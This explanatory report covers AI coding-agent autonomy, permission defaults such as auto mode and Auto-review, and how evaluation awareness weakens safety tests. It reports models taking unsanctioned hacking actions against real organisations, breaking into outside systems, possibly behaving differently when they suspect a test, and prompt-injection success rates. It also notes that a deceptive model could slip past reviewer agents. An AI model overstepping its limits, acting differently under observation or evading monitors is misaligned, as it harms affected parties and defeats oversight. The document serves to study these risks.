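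The improvement is not steady. Mythos 5 used material from outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

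### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had become better at recognizing tests. If the second explanation is right, a fall from 39% to 3.1% in a sandbox test may be a poor guide to how the models will behave for users.

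The concern is serious for Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic also observed that the model voiced this suspicion more often than Anthropic's other recent models.

A model can consider that it is being tested, or even believe it, without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure whether such suspicion affected behavior by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that a judge model scored each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that suspicion of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of records scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35%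 for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model overreaches in 3% of test runs, and in another 43% its suspicion influences some choice without any overreach. If suspicion never prevented overreach, the rate without it would still be 3%. If suspicion prevented overreach in every one of those runs, the rate would be 46%. The truth is probably much nearer the lower figure, since many of the affected choices may be minor, but the test results alone can't show that.

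Testers also cannot easily solve the problem by looking only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, a set of 200 would leave eight. Even if the model behaved well in all eight, its true rate of overreach could be as high as 31%. Those eight tasks might also be unusual, for example because they were too simple to raise suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but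 it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are imaginary. A test can therefore overstate or understate how far a model would overreach in real use.

The 96% figure mainly makes low overreach rates less reliable as forecasts. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate in the sandbox is good evidence that it can stay within limits, but weaker evidence that it will do so at work, where it may have less reason to suspect a test. Comparisons with older models are also less certain, because some of the apparent improvement could come from greater suspicion of being tested.

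A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects capability scores much less. A model that solves a difficult task has shown that it can, whatever it thought the task was for, although a model that suspects a test could deliberately underperform. Evidence of bad behavior also remains largely valid. If a model breaks the rules while it suspects that someone is testing its conduct, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful when it doesn't. The figure applies to one pre-release model in AISI's tests, so it can't be used to discount, for example, Gray Swan's rates for OpenAI's models.

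Testers could estimate the effect by running the same tasks in versions that look more or less like a test and comparing the rates. Reports from ordinary use avoid the problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an agent that followed instructions. The collection shows that agents overreach outside tests, but not how often, because the number of uneventful runs is unknown. Calculating a rate would also require records of ordinary runs, and developers hold most of those.

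## How do default settings change how agents are used and supervised?

Anthropic's published summaries of how people use its agents in ordinary work show how much people let an agent do before they step in, but not how often agents overreach. One of these, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers sessions in Claude Code and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API. At the time, Claude Code's default was to ask users to approve each action.

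### What users did under the old default

Many users moved away from that default as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn here is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

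Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen, so some may have wanted less oversight from the start and only later found the setting that allows it.

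The median length of a turn was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%). Anthropic could not tell whether the agent had stopped at the right moments.

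A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by customers' own agents. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to around ten actions. At that rate, users who interrupt 9% of turns step in about once every 110 actions, far less often than users who approve each step.

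The agent took 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject and five for novices. Much of that gap reflects differences in the tasks they gave it. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 140% more without the controls.

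### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded from the February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and it called the difference a *deployment overhang*. It based this conclusion mainly on two findings. The longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that Anthropic would expect if capability alone determined their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

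Neither observation establishes an overhang. Users take time to adopt a new model and learn what it can do, so turn lengths could grow smoothly even if better models caused all the growth. Anthropic also released new models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because the models needed less help.

Anthropic also mentions METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, when the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, close to the length of the 99.9th percentile turn. The horizon also assumes a 50% success rate, and users may want better odds before they leave an agent alone. The median turn of 45 seconds may just reflect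 that most requests are small.

A developer could get better evidence from an experiment that gives one model to two randomly chosen groups of users and lets it run with fewer stops in one group. The developer would then compare the finished work, the damage done and the time people spent checking. If the group with fewer stops did at least as well overall, the model could have handled more autonomy than it had in the other group. Testers could also estimate how long the tasks people assign would take a skilled person, and compare those times with the model's time horizon at the success rate users need.

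### Autonomy as a design decision

The idea of an overhang assumes that what a model can do is separate from what it does unsupervised. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for this separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and say a developer can choose the level even when the model, tools and environment stay the same. They name five levels after the user's role.

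| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except where it needs the user's approval |
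| 5 | Observer | The agent works without the user's involvement, and the user watches |

For example, if a user asks an agent for research on generative AI in the United States, at level 1 the user searches for reports and the agent summarises them when asked. At level 3, the agent plans the whole review, then asks the user which areas to explore further.

They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

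High capability doesn't force a developer to ship high autonomy. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action still has little autonomy. But users can change the settings a developer chooses. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's February study describes autonomy as depending jointly on the model, the user and the product, which fits this evidence better than treating it as the developer's choice alone.

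### How the defaults moved in 2026

Of three widely used coding agents, Claude Code changed its default the most.

| Product | Default permissions | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews actions in interactive sessions | Until August, users approved every file edit and command |
| Codex | The agent works freely in the project folder without network access, and the user approves anything beyond that | Users can hand approvals to a reviewer agent |
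| GitHub Copilot | The user approves requests, unless an administrator sets another default | Users can let a model approve clearly safe requests |

Claude Code's new default, auto mode, uses a classifier to block actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

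Anthropic previewed auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Version 2.1.283 extended this default to all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). That version was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described it. In September, scripted runs still started in manual mode, so a tester who automated Claude Code would have had different permissions from a customer using it interactively.

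The setting's name could also confuse a tester. Claude Code's configuration still calls manual mode "default", so a tester who selects "default" no longer gets the mode a new customer's session starts in.

In Codex, a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy sets when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends write access for folders under version control, where users can usually undo an edit, and read-only access elsewhere. In April, OpenAI introduced a reviewer agent called Auto-review. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a command-line flag to turn it on in August, which suggests that it was still optional. OpenAI turns on Auto-review in its own deployment and requires the sandbox, according to *Running Codex safely*.

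GitHub (2026) made model-judged approvals generally available in October. Copilot sends the user every request that its model doesn't classify as clearly safe, whereas Claude Code's classifier can block an action and let the agent continue without the user's input.

Anthropic's staggered switch could also provide evidence about deployment overhang. For several weeks after 14 August, Enterprise and API customers stayed on manual approval while the other plans moved to auto mode. Anthropic could compare how results changed in the two groups while both had access to the same models. So far it has published a weaker comparison. At Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more code changes for review, but they may already have been the heavier users.

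### How much is left to review?

A default that gives an agent more autonomy can remove nearly all requests for user approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users had to answer three requests instead of 720.

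Removing permission prompts does little harm if people weren't reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and the August announcement reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse dangerous commands. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

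Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Asking a person to approve everything auto mode allowed would have added little protection in this test. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people might read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk. The announcement also leaves out how many safe commands auto mode blocked. That number matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

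Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The rates also cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harmful actions.

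People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably just wanted a different design, but the gap suggests that reviewing a few plans may be a better use of a supervisor's time than reviewing hundreds of commands.

Fewer approvals don't reduce the amount of code to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading the code also won't reveal everything the agent did. An agent can send a file to an outside server without leaving a trace in the finished program, so *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats reviewing code and approving actions as separate jobs. In its survey of 203 users, summarised in CodeReport Global's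 *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

The choice of harness can also add to the supervisor's workload. Vats and Golev point out that turns in which the agent takes no action, which they found mainly in OpenCode, use tokens and keep the developer waiting.

### Which permissions are safe to ship?

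The number of harmful actions that go ahead depends on three quantities:

**harmful actions = N × h × (1 − c)**

Here *N* is the number of actions the agent proposes, *h* is the share that are harmful, and *c* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. In Anthropic's test, people failed to stop 86.4% of dangerous commands, and auto mode failed to stop 11%. If those rates held in real use, an agent under auto mode could propose almost eight times as many harmful actions as an agent reviewed by people before the same number went ahead.

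A higher default also increases *N*, because people give the agent more work when they don't have to watch it. Suppose a new model proposes harmful actions half as often as the old one, but the new default leads people to use it for three times as many actions. If the reviewer catches the same share of harmful actions, total harm rises by half.

The formula treats all harm as equal, so a developer also has to consider what happens when the reviewer misses something. A bad edit to a file under version control is easy to undo, but a deleted production database may not be. Auto-review denied 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of overeager behavior, such as sending data where it shouldn't go. Missing about one in ten may be acceptable in a sandbox without network access but unacceptable when the agent has full access to a company's servers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes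 changes to production systems themselves.

### What to retest when only the settings change

The same model can pass a safety test under one permission setting and fail it under another. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test attacks through hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. In July, the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
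| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Three Claude models, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |

The choice of setting changed the attack success rate by 13 points for Sol but hardly changed it for the Claude models, because almost no attacks on them succeeded even without the checks. Anthropic paid for the test, but the attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude. The comparison between companies is still imperfect because it left out both companies' own browser protections, and because OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

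Repeats of one scenario tend to have the same result, so the measured attack rate of zero in auto mode may rule out only true rates above about 4%, the limit for 72 independent attempts.

When a setting changes, a developer needs to rerun only the tests whose results depend on it. For example, if testers have already measured a model's best performance with full permissions and a strong harness, removing an approval prompt from the product won't raise that score.

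| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| A model takes over approvals from the user | Harmful actions caught, safe actions blocked, prompt injection, attempts to get around the reviewer |
| The agent gets network access or more folders | Data leaks, prompt injection, overreach |
| The agent may continue without an answer | What it does after asking a question that nobody answers |
| Effort, budget, tools or memory increase | Capability as shipped, then overreach |

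Small product updates can make such tests necessary. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release on 1 July that let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds. Users who stepped away could no longer rely on the agent to wait. A test that counted questions could have missed this change, because the model might have asked as many as before.

A new model also needs new tests even if the settings stay the same, because the developer measured the reviewer's performance on an older agent's actions. When OpenAI introduced Auto-review, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.
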